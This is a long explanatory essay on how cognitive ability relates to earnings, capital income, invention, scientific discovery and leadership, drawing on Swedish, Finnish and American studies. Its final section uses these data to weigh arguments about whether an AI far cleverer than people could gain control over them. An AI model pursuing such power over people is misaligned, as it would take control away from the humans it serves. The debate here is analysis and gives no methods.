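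Terviö called the difference a mystery after considering several other explanations. Swedish top earners may have taken more of their income as profit from companies they owned, which the wage figures don't include. But the Finnish tax system also encourages this, and leaving out business income changed the results there very little. Future high earners in Sweden may have tried less hard on the test, though Terviö had no evidence that they did.

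The blogger persistentruminator suggests in *IQ & Income* that the Swedish men were too early in their careers. In the Swedish paper's graphs, average ability still appears to rise with pay among men 20 years into their careers, but the curve is flatter at 10 years. Career stage may matter, but it doesn't explain the main disagreement, because both studies average earnings over roughly the same ages.

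### How able high earners are and how much able people earn

The Swedish plateau is a finding about the ability of high earners, and it can differ greatly from the return to ability, which is about how much able people earn.

Suppose that ability and the logarithm of earnings both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.35. Each extra SD of ability then raises expected log earnings by 0.35 SD, with no threshold at which the gain changes. The top 1% of earners average 2.67 SD above the mean in log earnings, but their average ability is only 0.35 × 2.67 = 0.93 SD above the mean, an IQ of about 114.

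These modest averages do not mean that ability stops helping. The table gives the chance of reaching the top 1% under the same assumptions.

| Ability | Expected log earnings | Chance of reaching the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average | average | 0.65% |
| +1 SD | +0.35 SD | 1.7% |
| +2 SD | +0.70 SD | 4.1% |
| +3 SD | +1.05 SD | 8.7% |

Someone three SDs above average in ability is about 13 times as likely to reach the top 1% as someone of average ability. In a population of a million, though, only about 23,000 people are more than two SDs above average, and about 1,300 of them reach the top 1%. The other 8,700 people in the top 1% have lower scores, because there are far more such people.

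The average ability of top earners, about one SD above the mean, is therefore close to what a straight line predicts. The flatness of the Swedish curve is harder to explain. A straight line predicts that men at the 90th percentile of earnings average only 0.45 SD above the mean in ability, and that this average roughly doubles by the top 1%.

Luck can produce such a plateau even when ability always helps. The Swedish researchers' hypothesis is based on a model that Denrell and Liu published in 2012, which Oikofuge explains in the blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*. In the model, simulated people attempt a task many times, and each success makes the next more likely. The most skilled already succeed nearly every time, so early luck can add little to their total. Moderately skilled people gain much more from it, and because there are far more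 of them, the lucky ones fill most of the top places.

A simpler example shows how average ability can even fall at the top. Suppose 10,000 people have moderate ability and 100 have exceptional ability. In the moderate group, 10% get a good job and 1% become rich. In the exceptional group, 50% get a good job and 2% become rich. Exceptional people then hold 50 of the 1,050 good jobs, or about 5%, but are only 2 of the 102 rich people, or about 2%. The rich are therefore less able on average than people with good jobs, even though exceptional ability doubles the chance of becoming rich.

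Estimates of earnings at each level of ability also show no plateau, even in Sweden. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, a review, cites an analysis of Swedish conscripts grouped by test score. Earnings rose most steeply with ability among the lowest scorers, and at similar rates across the other groups. In Finland, Terviö found that average earnings rank rose in almost a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability, and slightly faster above the 90th.

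### Why a curve can look steeper at the top

The steep Finnish and Norwegian curves do not establish increasing returns either. Both studies plot earnings in percentiles, which are unequal steps. On a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 51st percentile takes about 0.025 SD of earnings, while moving from the 98th to the 99th takes 0.27 SD, about 11 times as much. So if ability rises linearly with log earnings, it will rise much faster per earnings percentile near the top.

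Terviö also plotted the average percentile of ability against the percentile of earnings, and the curve still steepened. The straight line in the example would steepen too when plotted this way.

| Earnings | Average ability percentile in Finland | Average ability percentile on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60 | 59 |
| 90th percentile | 68 | 63 |
| Top 1% | 80 | 75 |

In both columns, the average rises by 12 percentiles between the 90th percentile of earnings and the top 1%, so the Finnish data are compatible with constant returns at the top.

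The example fits low earners less well. The straight line predicts steep differences in ability at the bottom too, but the Finnish curve is almost flat below the 40th percentile of earnings and dips at first. Terviö suspects that illness and unrecorded moves abroad leave some able men with little or no recorded income. Personality may also matter more among low earners. Lindqvist and Vestman (2011), in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, found that Swedish men with low pay or no job tended to lack noncognitive ability, which military psychologists assessed in interviews, rather than cognitive ability. Cognitive ability was a better predictor of earnings above the median.

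Whether the returns to ability increase also depends on whether earnings are measured in euros or on a logarithmic scale. If each SD of ability raises earnings by 20%, a man who would otherwise earn €40,000 gains €8,000 from the first SD, €9,600 from the second and €11,520 from the third, but the same 20% gain is constant on a logarithmic scale. Someone estimating how much ability adds to an economy would normally use euros, but the increase then partly reflects how unequal pay is. The curve would be flatter for the same abilities in a country that paid its professionals less.

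The three countries' nine-point scores cannot show what happens among exceptionally able people, because the highest score is designed to cover everyone more than 1.75 SD above average, an IQ of about 126. A man with an IQ of 127 and one with an IQ of 160 would both get a nine.

### Income from capital

Wages leave out interest, dividends and gains on property or shares. *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) compared wages with this capital income for Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975, using test scores from age 18 and tax records for 2005 to 2007.

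| | Labour earnings | Capital income |
|---|---|---|
| Average per year | $31,850 | $3,353 |
| Slope per SD of ability, on a log scale | 0.183 | 0.560 |
| The same slope as a percentage | about 20% | about 75% |
| Average gain per SD in dollars | $6,634 | $1,694 |
| Variation in log income that ability explains | 5.0% | 5.2% |

In percentage terms, capital income rises with ability about three times as steeply as earnings do. This is the sense in which the paper describes ability as a much better predictor of capital income. But ability explains about 5% of the variation in either kind of income, so a test score predicts an individual's capital income no more accurately than his earnings. In dollars, a higher score adds more to earnings than to capital income, because most men have little capital income.

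A few very large incomes also account for much of the average dollar gain in capital income per SD of ability. When Bastani and colleagues left out the top 1% of capital incomes, that gain fell from $1,694 to $602. Leaving out the top 1% of labour earnings reduced the gain in earnings by a smaller share, from $6,634 to $5,402.

Able men might get more capital income by saving more or by investing better. Adjusting for savings over the previous five years reduced the slope from 0.56 to 0.45, so savings explain some of the slope. Men with higher scores also earned better returns. The average interest rate on bank deposits was 1.09%, and each SD of ability added about 0.08 percentage points. On listed shares, which returned about 15% a year, each SD added 0.83 points. These small differences compound, so a man who earns slightly higher returns for 30 years can end up much richer.

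The military tested very few women, so Bastani and colleagues used school grades to compare the sexes. The slopes for women, 0.15 for earnings and 0.52 for capital income, were almost identical to those for men. *The Capital Advantage* (Bastani, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, again found that ability was more strongly associated with capital income than with labour income.

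These results matter for the Swedish plateau because a study of wages may miss much of what the ablest rich men earn. Bastani and colleagues note that high-ability men tend to shift income from wages to capital, which Sweden taxes at a flat rate. An engineer who owns a company and pays himself in dividends would look like a modest earner in wage data. This might flatten the Swedish curve, but it doesn't explain why similar incentives in Finland don't flatten the curve there.

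### What pay leaves out

Pay depends on the labour market as well as on ability, so it can change when ability does not. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (Izadi and Tuhkuri, 2024) found that the payoff to cognitive skill in Finland fell between 2001 and 2015, while the payoff to extraversion rose. Employers probably came to value other qualities more, or found that more people could do the analytical work. Finnish men presumably did not become worse at solving problems for their employers. In Sweden, the slope for labour earnings stayed near 0.2 from the 1990s to the 2010s, but the slope for capital income rose from about 0.45 to between 0.55 and 0.60.

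Some workers can also claim a share of profits they did little to create. Pay in Swedish finance rose rapidly over several decades, and Böhm, in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, looked for a matching rise in talent. Talent in finance had not risen, either on average or among the most able workers, and changes in what other industries paid for skill did not explain the rise in pay. Böhm concluded that finance workers were capturing a growing share of rents, meaning income above what it would take to attract people of similar ability. Using pay to measure ability would therefore have wrongly suggested that finance workers were becoming more able.

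Inherited wealth raises income independently of ability. Among the Swedish heirs whom Bastani and colleagues studied, those who received a bequest had nearly twice the capital income of those who received nothing. But bequests explained little of the return to ability, since adjusting for them reduced the slope only from 0.58 to 0.55.

Higher scores raise pay mostly by getting men into better-paid work, and only slightly by raising their pay within it. In the Swedish data, the return to ability in labour earnings fell from 0.18 to 0.08 among men with the same education, and to 0.03 among men who also had the same occupation. Ability seems to work through education from an early age. Falch and Sandgren (2008), in *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle*, followed people from Malmö whose ability had been measured at age 10, before they chose how long to study,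 and found that most of the return to ability in their later earnings came through schooling.

The small return within occupations may mean that ability makes little difference once someone is doing a job, or that employers pay by job title and can't tell how much each worker contributes. A hospital may pay two doctors the same even if one makes half as many mistakes. Able people may also prefer interesting work to well-paid work, and so produce valuable results for low pay. Records of results other than pay would help to separate these possibilities, and the few that exist can look quite different from pay records. For example, roughly 7% of top-scoring Finnish men became inventors.

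### Comparing brothers

All the figures so far are associations, and growing up in a well-off family may raise both scores and incomes. Bastani and colleagues therefore compared brothers, who share parents, a home and about half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Kolk and Barclay did the same in their study of Swedish men's family size.

When brothers are compared with each other, the slope for labour earnings falls from 0.183 to 0.142, or about 22%, and the slope for capital income falls from 0.576 to 0.335, or 42%. A man one SD above his brother in ability still has, on average, about 15% higher earnings and 40% higher capital income. Family background seems to matter more for capital income than for earnings, which makes sense if parents pass on shares and investment advice as well as ability.

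Comparing brothers probably overstates the effect of family background, because test scores contain measurement error. Suppose that error makes up 10% of the variation in scores and that brothers' scores correlate at 0.5. Subtracting one brother's score from the other's removes what they share but keeps both errors, so error makes up 20% of the variation in the differences. Error therefore shrinks the slope by 20% between brothers, compared with 10% in the whole population. Even if family background had no effect, the slope would be about 11% lower between brothers than in the population. That would account for half of the fall in the slope for earnings and about a quarter of the fall for capital income.

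Comparing identical twins also controls for almost all genetic differences, but their scores are so similar that measurement error is a serious problem. If twins' scores correlate at 0.85, error of the same size makes up two-thirds of the differences between them. A twin study would then find only a third of the true return to ability, and readers might wrongly attribute the rest to genes or family.

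Differences between brothers can also bias the result upwards, because a healthier or more determined brother may do better both on the test and at work. When Bastani and colleagues compared men of the same height and with the same rating from the military psychologists, the slope fell from 0.183 to 0.125 for earnings and from 0.56 to 0.46 for capital income. Some of the apparent return to cognitive ability is therefore probably due to personality, although psychologists may also rate clever men more highly in an interview.

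Even a perfect estimate from comparing brothers would describe what one man gains when everyone else stays the same. Some of that gain may be other people's loss, as when a higher score gets him a place at medical school that would otherwise have gone to another applicant.

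## Discovery and invention among exceptionally able people

Patents and scientific discoveries are closer than pay is to what people expect much greater intelligence to produce. They are also rare, so to learn how they vary with ability near the top of the human range, researchers have to identify many very able people early and then wait decades.

### Twelve-year-olds who took a university entrance exam

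The best-known project of this kind is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. The psychologist Julian Stanley began its talent searches in 1972 (Nature, 2016). Ordinary school tests can't separate very able children from exceptionally able ones, because both get nearly every question right, so Stanley gave children under 13 the SAT, an American university entrance exam for 17- and 18-year-olds. The exam had a maths section and a verbal section, each marked out of 800. Children who scored in the top 1% for their age could join the study.

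Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, divided more than 2,300 participants into quarters by their combined scores and compared their achievements more than 25 years later. The top quarter did much better than the bottom quarter. RIOT IQ, which sells intelligence tests, gives the odds ratios between these two groups as 3.56 for earning a doctorate, 3.01 for holding a patent, 4.55 to 4.97 for publishing literary or scholarly work, and 2.31 for having an income in the top 5%.

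An odds ratio can make a difference sound larger than it is. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of the bottom quarter earned a doctorate, an odds ratio of 3.56 means that about 60% of the top quarter did, twice the share. For rarer outcomes, the odds ratio is closer to the ratio of the percentages. If 5% of the bottom quarter held a patent, an odds ratio of 3.01 means that about 14% of the top quarter did.

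The tripled odds of a patent reflect a larger difference in ability than the top and bottom quarters would show in a representative sample of the top 1%, where their average IQs would differ by about 11 points. Park (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, analysed 2,409 participants from the study. About 380 of them came from a group that Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006) had followed in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, whose members were in the top 0.01%. A representative sample of 2,409 would include about 24 people at that level.

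Park checked university websites and patent databases to see what the participants had achieved. The table gives the average SAT scores, earned before age 13, of people who later reached each outcome in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

| Later outcome | Maths | Verbal |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's or master's as highest degree | 575 | 450 |
| Patent | 626 | 471 |
| PhD | 642 | 499 |
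| Tenure-track post, other US university | 659 | 478 |
| Tenure-track post, top-50 US university | 697 | 534 |

Of the participants, 18 (0.7%) held one of these posts at a top-50 university. The lowest maths score among them was 580, higher than the scores of more than 60% of participants. If maths scores made no difference, the chance of all 18 coming from the top 40% would be about 1 in 15 million.

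More able children also tend to stay in education longer, which might explain why they later produce more patents and papers. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) therefore compared people with the same level of degree, in a sample of 1,586. Whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, those with higher childhood maths scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

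The balance between participants' maths and verbal scores also varied with what they went on to produce. Those with patents had averaged 155 points more in maths than in the verbal section, while those who published novels or non-fiction books had scored about the same in both. In *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) conclude that the level of ability predicts how much people achieve and the pattern of abilities predicts the field in which they achieve it.

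### From the top 1% to the top 0.01%

About 2% of Americans earn a doctorate, compared with 22% of people who test in the top 1%, according to Infoproc (2013). Lubinski and Benbow report that among people in the top 0.01%, the rate was 44% in their own study and 37% in a similar one at Duke University. Doctorates have a low ceiling as a measure of achievement, though, because the share of people who earn one can double only a few times before it reaches 100%.

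Academic posts give a less consistent result. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) found in *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* that 4.1% of the top 1% had tenure at a major research university about four decades after selection. In the top 0.01%, 7.5% had tenure in the precocious-youth study, but only 4.3% did in the Duke study. The groups in the top 0.01% were about a decade younger, so more of them may have won tenure later. Even so, the Duke figure does not clearly show that a much higher score led to more top academic posts.

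Erik Hoel argues in *IQ discourse is increasingly unhinged* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that the difference between a high IQ and a super-high one seems to have no real-world consequences. He also objects that the researchers who studied exceptionally able children did more than watch them grow up. A reader's comment on Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* quotes Hoel as saying that 95% of one such group had some form of accelerated schooling. Stanley wanted to help such children and encouraged acceleration.

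Help that nearly everyone in a group receives can make the group outperform the general population, but it cannot by itself explain why some members outperform others. It could explain more of the difference if the highest scorers received the most help. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* notes that differences within the top 1% also appear in random samples of able people, where Stanley's programmes are a less likely explanation. The differences may be smaller in other studies. RIOT IQ cites a 2014 study by Jonathan Wai in which the top quarter of the top 1% earned doctorates at only 1.52 times the rate of the bottom quarter.

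### Mathematical Olympiad contestants with equal scores

The International Mathematical Olympiad separates people who would all score near the maximum on most tests. Small national teams of school pupils attempt the same six problems, each marked out of seven. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed the careers of thousands of contestants from 1981 to 2000. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The Misallocation of International Math Talent* (2018), describes their finding that each extra point went with a higher chance of earning a maths PhD, being heavily cited, and winning the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

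High scorers at mathematics Olympiads win medals, and a medal might help a teenager get into a famous university. Scores could then predict careers even if talent made no further difference. An early draft of the research (Gaulé, 2018) presents evidence that scores predict careers because of differences in talent, rather than because early success leads to later success. But Olympiad scores also depend on training, and they measure skill at one kind of mathematics rather than general cognitive ability.

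Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and receive 56% fewer citations than those from rich countries.

These figures may understate how much a contestant's country matters. A teenager who reaches a given score with little coaching is probably more talented than one who reaches it after years of special classes. If coaching is scarcer in poor countries, their contestants would have produced more than rich-country contestants with the same scores, given the same conditions.

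### Inventors in Finland

The precocious-youth and Olympiad studies cover only people who are far above average. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) covers almost the whole range of ability by linking Finnish men's military test scores to patent records. About 7% of the top scorers on the visuospatial test, which involves reasoning about shapes, became inventors, compared with under 1% of those who scored below the median.

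Men with top scores were at least seven times as likely to invent something as men in the lower half, though 93% of the top scorers never did. Among brothers close in age, higher scorers were still more likely to become inventors, so family background cannot explain the whole difference. Parental income mattered too, but much less once the researchers allowed for the parents' education and the son's own score.

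Opportunity may matter more in the United States. *The Next Einstein Could Be From Anywhere* cites an estimate that the country would produce four times as much innovation if women, minorities and people who grew up poor were as likely to become inventors as men from well-off homes. The estimate assumes the additional inventors would be as productive as existing ones.

### Why a few people produce so much

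Most people produce no inventions, and a few produce dozens. About 7% of Park's participants held a patent, and together they held 817, an average of about 4.6 each. One participant in the Duke study had 43.

Test scores are much less spread out, partly because test-makers often convert ranks into positions on a bell curve. Raw scores also tend to cluster in the middle, because each is the sum of many questions worth only a little, and someone who does well on some and badly on others ends up near the average.

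Research output may be closer to a product than a sum. The physicist William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, proposed this in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). He listed eight things a scientist must do to publish a paper:

- think of a good problem
- work on it effectively
- recognise a worthwhile result
- decide when to stop and write it up
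- write adequately
- profit from criticism
- submit the paper to a journal
- persist with any changes the journal wants

If output P is F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈, where each F is a person's strength in one of eight factors, someone who is 50% better than a colleague in all eight produces 1.5⁸, or about 26 times as much. Someone who never submits anything publishes nothing, however strong they are in the other seven.

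Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log P = log F₁ + … + log F₈. If the eight factors vary independently, this sum roughly follows a bell curve, so P has a long upper tail. Suppose being one SD better at any factor multiplies output by 1.5. One SD in log P is then ln 1.5 × √8, or about 1.15, which multiplies output by about 3.1. The most productive 10% of scientists would produce about 45% of the total, and the top 1% about 12%, even though nobody would be extremely far ahead on most of the factors.

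Improving one factor alone gives a much smaller gain. A scientist who becomes 50% better only at solving problems produces 50% more. Someone three SDs above average at problem-solving and average on the other seven factors produces 1.5³, or about 3.4, times the typical amount. A scientist would have to be 26 times as good at problem-solving to produce 26 times as much through that factor alone.

The same percentage improvement in one factor also adds more output for someone who is already strong in the others. A 50% gain adds one paper every 20 years for a scientist who publishes one a decade, but two papers a year for a scientist who publishes four a year. This is one reason an Olympiad contestant's talent may produce more in a country with good universities, where more of the other factors are in place.

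Shockley's model still allows unlimited gains from a single factor, because a thousandfold improvement in problem-solving would multiply output by a thousand. Other reasonable models limit these gains. If the eight factors were instead stages of work that take equal time, a scientist who completed one stage instantly would save an eighth of the time and produce only about 14% more. A long upper tail in output is good evidence that several advantages combine, but it cannot show how far one of them could make up for the rest.

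### The two laureates Terman missed

In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs and followed them through life. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but according to Nature, his tests missed two children who later won the physics prize, Shockley and Luis Alvarez.

Terman's failure to select two future laureates is weak evidence against the value of a high IQ, because he excluded far more children than he selected. Suppose he had chosen exactly the top 1%, and that each of them was 20 times as likely as other children to win a Nobel Prize. Only about 17% of laureates would then come from the top 1%, and the chance that any two laureates both came from outside it would be about 69%. Even if each child in the top 1% were 100 times as likely to win, the chance of missing both laureates would be about 25%.

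The same calculation counts against exaggerated claims for test scores. Unless the relation between scores and discovery is extremely steep, most people who make important discoveries will score below any very high cut-off. Terman's study is also poor evidence that high IQ leads to success. The Templeton Foundation notes that he wrote letters of recommendation for many of the people he was studying, so some of their success may have been due to him.

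Results were similarly disappointing at Hunter College Elementary School, which selected young children in New York for very high IQ. Many of its pupils became well educated and prosperous, but none became famous for a great achievement. Gwern points out in *Genius Revisited Revisited* that the school was small and tested its pupils very early, when scores predict adult ability poorly. If early scores correlate at 0.6 with adult scores, children who average 150 at age five will average only about 130 as adults.

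### A threshold for creativity

Some psychologists accept that ability helps people learn but doubt that more of it makes already able people more creative. Wai and Brown (2021) review this idea, called the threshold hypothesis, in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. Researchers often trace it to the psychologist J. P. Guilford. Some versions place the threshold at an IQ of about 120. Another predicts that very high ability hinders creativity, and another that the threshold exists only for people who are not very open to new experiences.

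Wai and Brown find little support for a threshold. Several of the studies that reported one were small, and the reported thresholds differed. Larger studies usually found none, and Guilford himself did not find one either.

The precocious-youth study is stronger evidence on this point, because all its participants had scores equivalent to an IQ of about 135 or more. If extra ability stopped mattering at 120, its top and bottom quarters should have produced similar numbers of patents and publications. The Olympiad results make a threshold at even higher levels of ability less likely in mathematics, but they cannot rule one out in fields that depend less on mathematical reasoning.

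Defenders of the hypothesis can make the more modest claim that ability is necessary but not sufficient for creative achievement. Studies that Wai and Brown cite found that people with below-average reasoning in childhood rarely had notable creative achievements later. *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses* describes a similar minimum at one American university, where no student with an SAT maths score below about 600 averaged more than 3.5 out of 4 in physics and maths courses. Greater ability could still help people above such a minimum.

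Creative achievement is only weakly related to cognitive ability in the general population. Wai and Brown report a correlation of 0.16 for creative achievement overall and 0.19 for science. Most of the studies behind these figures asked people to list their own achievements, and they excluded gifted samples, so they may miss much of what happens among the most able people.

Even when ability correlates only weakly with output, very able people can be much more likely than others to be among the most productive. Suppose ability correlates at 0.2 with the logarithm of output, and output varies as much as in the example based on Shockley's model. People three SDs above average in ability would produce about twice as much, on average, as people of average ability, and would have a 3.9% chance of being among the most productive 1%, compared with 0.9% for people of average ability.

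### Resources, rivals and credit

Early success brings resources that make later success easier. A scientist with an impressive first paper may get a better post, better students and larger grants. Suppose this lets her output grow by 10% a year, while an equally able colleague's grows by 5%. After 25 years she would produce about 3.2 times as much as the colleague. Some of the apparent return to childhood ability may come from this process, in which a high score leads to a good university and the university's resources produce much of the later success. Gaulé's evidence makes it less likely that medals explain the Olympiad results, but a medal is only one of many possible early advantages.

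Universities have a limited number of tenured posts, so one scientist may get tenure at another's expense. A study of who gets tenure therefore cannot show that a population of abler scientists would discover more. Studies of patents and papers have a milder version of this problem, because a rival might have reached the same result soon afterwards.

*Improving Gifted Talent Development* cites an estimate that about 100 scientists saved over 5.5 billion lives through discoveries such as penicillin, the measles vaccine and the chlorination of water. That total credits the discoverers with every life saved, as if nobody else would have made the same discoveries. If someone else would have developed a vaccine five years later, the discoverer's contribution was the lives saved in those five years.

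Despite these objections, extra ability probably helps people discover and invent things even well above an IQ of 135. The precocious-youth study, the Olympiad and the Finnish records all support this, and they have different weaknesses. It is much less certain how large the effect is and whether returns increase. The chance of exceeding a high threshold of output can rise more and more steeply with ability even when each SD adds the same amount to log output, so the sharp rise in inventors among top Finnish scorers doesn't establish increasing returns.

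Much of what people achieve also depends on things other than ability. In the top 0.01% of the precocious-youth study, 85% had no patent and over 92% had no tenured post at a research university. Lubinski and colleagues compared 380 people from this group with 586 graduate students from top-ranked American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. The two groups were about equally successful by their mid-30s. A test at the age of 12 had therefore identified future high achievers about as well as leading universities did a decade later. But the universities chose students partly for their work and determination, and those students did as well as the children chosen for their scores.

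## Leadership, power and the argument that the cleverest people do not rule

Ability helps people discover and invent things, but presidents and company bosses are seldom known for high test scores. Sceptics take this as evidence that ability brings little power, and therefore that a machine cleverer than any person would not easily gain control over people. The military test scores used in the Swedish research on earnings also show how able the country's leaders are.

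### Why sceptics expect ability to bring little power

Chollet made the argument in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. If the brain alone determined how well people solve problems, he wrote, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. Because they don't, he concluded that "exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, confer you with proportionally exceptional power". Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

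Chollet's explanation is that people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do. A potential genius 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. He expects the same limit to apply to machines, so an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably become no more capable than a smart person. In his view, civilisation as a whole improves our ability to solve problems at a roughly steady pace.

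In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, where others can judge each piece of work on its own merits. They doubt that it will gain as much from planning years ahead. Complex weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast lengthens, until a simple rule does as well. Barak and Edelman expect a similar pattern in plans for companies and countries, which depend on large numbers of unpredictable people. They also argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of test scores.

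Grace points out that money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence should eventually outweigh an advantage in these. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Many people who become famous through cognitive skill, such as comedians and novelists, display it rather than use it to make decisions. Grace would expect the reverse if intelligence were so useful for strategy, but concedes that the pattern may only reflect which professions give huge rewards to a few winners.

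Grace also observes that elephants do not rule gnats. This is weaker evidence, because elephants have little to gain from ruling gnats. Also, humans are cleverer than elephants and largely decide where elephants can live.

### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman took their figures from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which linked Swedish election records to military tests of men born between 1951 and 1980. The average man scores about 5.1 on the nine-point cognitive scale, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. Psychologists also interviewed men who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score based on traits such as social maturity, persistence and emotional stability. The table gives averages for 2011. Both scores cover only men, but the earnings figures include women.

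| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |

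Members of parliament average about 0.7 SD above other men, an IQ of about 110, while doctors average about 118. But politicians' scores rise with rank. Across six elections from 1991 to 2010, the average score was 5.6 for unsuccessful council candidates, 6.0 for councillors, 6.4 for mayors and 6.7 for members of parliament. Elected politicians also scored higher than their own siblings, and this gap was about 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population, so family background explains less than half of their advantage.

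In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) used the same military tests to study executives. Their sample contained about 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, 26,000 of whom ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010. Chief executives of companies with assets under 100 million kronor (about $13 million) scored 0.45 SD above average in cognitive ability. The 148 who ran companies with assets above 10 billion kronor scored 1.04 SD above average, an IQ of about 116. In the psychologists' interviews, these 148 averaged 1.3 SD above other men, and they were 4.4 cm taller. In predicting who would become a chief executive, the interview score had nearly twice the weight of the cognitive score.

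These averages show that leaders do not come mainly from the top 0.1%, since such a group would average close to 9. They are weaker evidence of how useful ability is to a leader, because average ability in a job also depends on how people get the job. Medical schools choose students largely by grades, whereas voters and company boards look for other things. Doctors could therefore score higher than chief executives even if an extra SD of ability did more good in a boardroom than in a hospital.

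Barak and Edelman anticipate part of this objection. Large companies pay their chief executives so much that, if cleverer ones would do better, boards should already be hiring them. But boards can't choose intelligence separately from other traits, and a cleverer candidate may be less persistent or worse at managing others.

Comparing people within the same job avoids some of these problems. Among Swedish chief executives, each standard deviation of cognitive ability is associated with about 13% higher pay, after allowing for the interview score and height. The relation is close to a straight line, even when Adams and colleagues divide the highest scorers into four groups. The figure falls to about 7% among executives of companies of the same size, so part of the gain comes from abler men running bigger companies. They may run bigger companies because a good decision is worth more there.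 Bigger companies also have more candidates to choose from, which would raise their executives' scores regardless of how much ability is worth to the company.

Company results give the sceptics more support. Adams and colleagues followed about 1,700 executives who moved between companies, and estimated each one's effect on outcomes such as debt, investment and profit. Cognitive ability, the interview score, height and the year of testing together explained only 1.5% to 3.1% of the variation in these effects. Cleverer executives were associated with slightly lower operating profits relative to assets, though this may be because struggling companies sought them out. The estimates are also noisy, since some rest on only four yearly observations per executive.

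### How few leaders a rare group can supply

As with top earners, the average ability of leaders is a poor guide to an able person's chance of becoming a leader. Figures from Adams and colleagues allow only an approximate estimate of that chance for the 148 large companies, because the published percentages are rounded.

| Cognitive score | Share of all men | Share of large-company chief executives | Number of chief executives | Chance of being one |
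|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 75% | 31% | 46 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 7 | 13% | 31% | 46 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 8 | 8% | 21% | 31 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 9 | 4% | 17% | 25 | 1 in 2,000 |

Men with the top score were about five times as likely to run a large company as other men. But there were 24 times as many other men, so they supplied 83% of the chief executives. The table shows no level above which more ability stops helping, although the last increase, from a score of 8 to 9, involves so few men that it could be due to chance.

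The same arithmetic weakens Barak and Edelman's test, because geniuses could be scarce among leaders even if each genius had a large advantage. Suppose that people in the top 0.1% were each 50 times as likely as anyone else to lead a large company. They would still supply only about 5% of the leaders, or seven of the 148. To supply half, they would each need to be about 1,000 times as likely as anyone else to lead one.

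That doesn't mean the advantage is large. The measured advantage is a factor of five for the top 4%, and some of it may reflect family background or education. It also comes from competition for a fixed number of posts, as with university tenure.

### Ambition, followers and advisers

Adams and colleagues doubt that a lack of interest explains why so few able men become chief executives of large companies. They looked at about 54,000 men whose cognitive ability, interview score and height, taken together, were better than those of the median large-company chief executive. Many able people would rather be doctors or professors than run anything, and only a third of these men worked in corporate management. But that third was still about 18,000 men, including 3,610 who ran smaller companies, and there were only 148 posts at the top. Some of the 18,000 may have been content where they were,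 but a lack of ambition could explain the result only if most of them were. The researchers suggest that experience, connections and luck matter as well.

Leaders also need followers who understand them. In 2017 the leadership researcher John Antonakis and colleagues reported that managers' leadership, as rated by other people, peaked at an IQ of about 120. These are ratings, so a company's results could still improve with managers above that level. If the peak arises because people struggle to follow someone much cleverer than they are, it should come at a higher IQ among physicists than in a typical office.

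A much abler mind could partly overcome this problem by explaining itself well. Barak and Edelman note that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates can learn it. But Barak and Edelman doubt that every good plan can be explained so easily. In chess, the only justification for sacrificing a queen may be a huge tree of possible replies. They think sensible boards would refuse a strategy of that kind from an AI chief executive, because the company would have to follow it blindly for years.

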